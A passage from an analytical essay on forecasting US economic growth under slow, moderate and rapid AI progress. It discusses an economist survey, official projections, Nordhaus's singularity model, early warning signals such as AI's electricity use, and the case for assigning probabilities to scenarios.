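| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy therefore matters about fifty times as much as disagreement about AI, and both are small compared with the uncertainty individual economists report.

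The method could have produced the opposite result. The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. One sees a 40% chance of rapid progress and expects 8% growth in that case and 2% otherwise. The other sees a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4% in the same two cases. For this pair, differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variation. In the economists' actual answers, they account for only 5%, because most expect fairly similar growth in all three scenarios.

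For the same reason, the result may not apply to people who take explosive growth seriously. If rapid AI adds only 0.7 percentage points to growth compared with moderate progress, two economists can disagree completely about its probability and still make similar forecasts. If rapid AI raises growth from 2% to 30%, each 10 percentage points of probability add 2.8 points to expected growth, so disagreement about that probability leads to very different forecasts.

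The categories are also broad. Two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different machines, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it, and the resulting difference in their forecasts would look like disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think this had only a limited effect, since the written answers showed that respondents interpreted the scenarios similarly. They also mention that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth.

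A shorter version of the survey, which another expert panel answered in February 2026, gives their conclusion some support, because greater confidence in rapid AI progress did not come with higher growth forecasts. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but expected slightly lower growth in that scenario for 2025–2029 (3.0%, compared with 3.3% in the main survey).

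### Official projections and the forecasters' record

Official forecasters expect even less change. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine other forecasts of American growth for 2025–2029, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. These eight included forecasts from the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. The exception was the White House budget office, at 2.8%. For 2045–2049, the CBO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, project growth between 1.3% and 1.6%. The CBO expects growth in total factor productivity to rise slightly over the same period, from 0.8% to 1.1% a year, so the slowdown presumably comes from slower workforce growth.

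The projections available in early 2026 are central forecasts, so a government that budgets around one of them has no estimate of what would happen in a boom. Even the modest gap between annual growth of 1.5% and the surveyed economists' 2.5% would make the economy 28% larger after 25 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with the Chicago Fed and several universities, had earlier collected forecasts about AI itself. In a 2022 tournament, it asked superforecasters and experts how well AI would do on several benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. It later calculated that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of under 10%, and experts about 25%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so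 in July 2025.

Given this record, it would be reasonable to raise the survey's estimates of a 13% to 18% chance of rapid progress, but doing so would change the growth forecasts very little. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median economist would expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s. Growth would be much higher only if the economists were also wrong about how rapid progress affects the economy, and a poor record on benchmarks is only weak evidence of that.

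### Signals that would appear early

GDP would be a slow way to find out who is right. Suppose average growth is either 2.5% or 3.5%, and growth in a single year typically differs from the average by 1.5 points. It would take about nine years of data for the one-point gap to reach twice the standard error of the measured average. Growth of 30% would be obvious within a year, but too late for GDP to serve as a warning.

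The economists' other forecasts suggest where to look sooner. The table gives their medians for 2030, except that the growth row covers 2025–2029.

| Measure | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Work hours that use generative AI | 3.4% | 8% | 13% | 24% |
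| AI's share of US electricity | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

AI use and AI's electricity consumption are both about three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so these measures should distinguish the scenarios well before GDP does. Both could mislead, however, because people may use AI for many hours without getting much more done, and more efficient chips could keep electricity use down while AI's output grew rapidly. If both measures rose quickly and productivity did not, the most likely explanation would be that AI was spreading without yet having much economic effect.

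Nordhaus tried to design signals of a sudden change in growth before the current wave of AI. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he uses "singularity" to mean a sharp rise in economic growth driven by computing. His model depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though innovation does not, because capital takes over a growing share of the economy.

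If the economy were approaching a singularity, productivity growth should be rising and capital's share of income should be moving towards 100%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about Nordhaus's paper, counts four of his six predictions as failures because the data moved in the opposite direction. According to the post, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

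The productivity test still gave a negative result in 2025. Total factor productivity had grown by about 1% a year over the previous five years, compared with about 2% in the decades after the Second World War. New figures come out every quarter, but it takes several years to tell a lasting change from a temporary rise. Productivity can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as when firms lay off their least productive workers in a recession. Official figures may also miss the value of new products.

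Capital's share of income moves slowly even on Nordhaus's path. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2. If capital starts with a third of income, a tenfold increase in effective capital per worker raises its share only to 44%, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 67%. If the elasticity is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti believe, more capital lowers its share unless machines also take over new tasks. A falling share would therefore be evidence against Nordhaus's route to a singularity, but not against one that relies on automating more and more tasks. The "not before 2100" conclusion extends trends from before AI did much research, so a structural break would make it out of date.

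Signals from inside AI laboratories should appear long before any effect on GDP. A company can track each month how much of its research AI does, but this share is hard to interpret. Suppose AI does its part of the work almost instantly, and people need as long as before for the rest. Research is then twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, ten times as fast at 90% and 20 times as fast at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the speed, just as going from 0% to 50% does. A chart of the share could flatten out just as research was speeding up most. It could also overstate progress if the company gave AI a lot of new work that was easy to automate but not very useful. An independent measure of how fast the research produces results would help detect both problems.

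The length of a development cycle is more relevant to an explosion, because each round of the feedback loop takes at least one cycle. If cycles took 12, 9 and 6.75 months, an observer inside the company would need a little over two years to see all three. Outsiders mostly see release dates, which can mislead them. A company can release small updates more often without shortening the underlying cycle, or use a new model internally for months before announcing it. Shorter cycles would also matter little if each one produced a smaller improvement.

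A single signal probably won't show whether a boom is coming, but even a weak one should change a mixed forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of a boom and then sees a signal that would appear in 80% of cases before a boom and in 20% of cases otherwise. Out of 100 such cases, the signal appears in 8 that lead to a boom and 18 that don't, so the chance of a boom rises to 31%. In the earlier example, mean output after ten years rises from 2.48 to 5.1 times today's level, while the median stays at 1.22. Two signals of the same strength would raise the chance to 64%, but only if they were independent, which AI use and AI's electricity consumption clearly aren't.

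### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Some forecasters describe several futures and decline to say how likely each one is, as Korinek and colleagues did in their three scenarios for Anthropic. One good reason is that nobody has a set of past AI booms from which to calculate a frequency, so a figure such as 14% can look much more precise than the judgement behind it. Another is that a probability can distract people from whether their plans would work. Bank regulators don't need to agree on the odds of a severe recession to test whether a bank could survive one, and a government could test its unemployment system against the extreme scenario in the same way.

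Money spent on preparing for one future isn't available for another, so anyone who acts on the scenarios has to weigh them. If the forecaster provides no probabilities, readers will supply their own, perhaps by treating the middle scenario as the most likely or all three as equally likely. A vivid scenario may seem more probable because it is easy to imagine. Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to learn from, because no outcome can count against them. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematics medal turned out to be a bad forecast, and other forecasters can now learn from that.

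A rough probability is often enough to decide whether a measure is worth taking. If a measure costs 1 now and prevents a loss of 50 in the rapid scenario, it is worth taking whenever that scenario's probability is above 2%. At least three quarters of the surveyed economists put it at 6.7% or more, so they could agree on the measure even though their estimates differ. If the measure prevents a loss of only 10, the threshold rises to 10%, which is the economists' median estimate, so their disagreement about the probability would matter. Authors who don't want to assign probabilities to their scenarios could at least publish these break-even probabilities, which depend on costs and losses that are easier to estimate than the chance of the rapid scenario.
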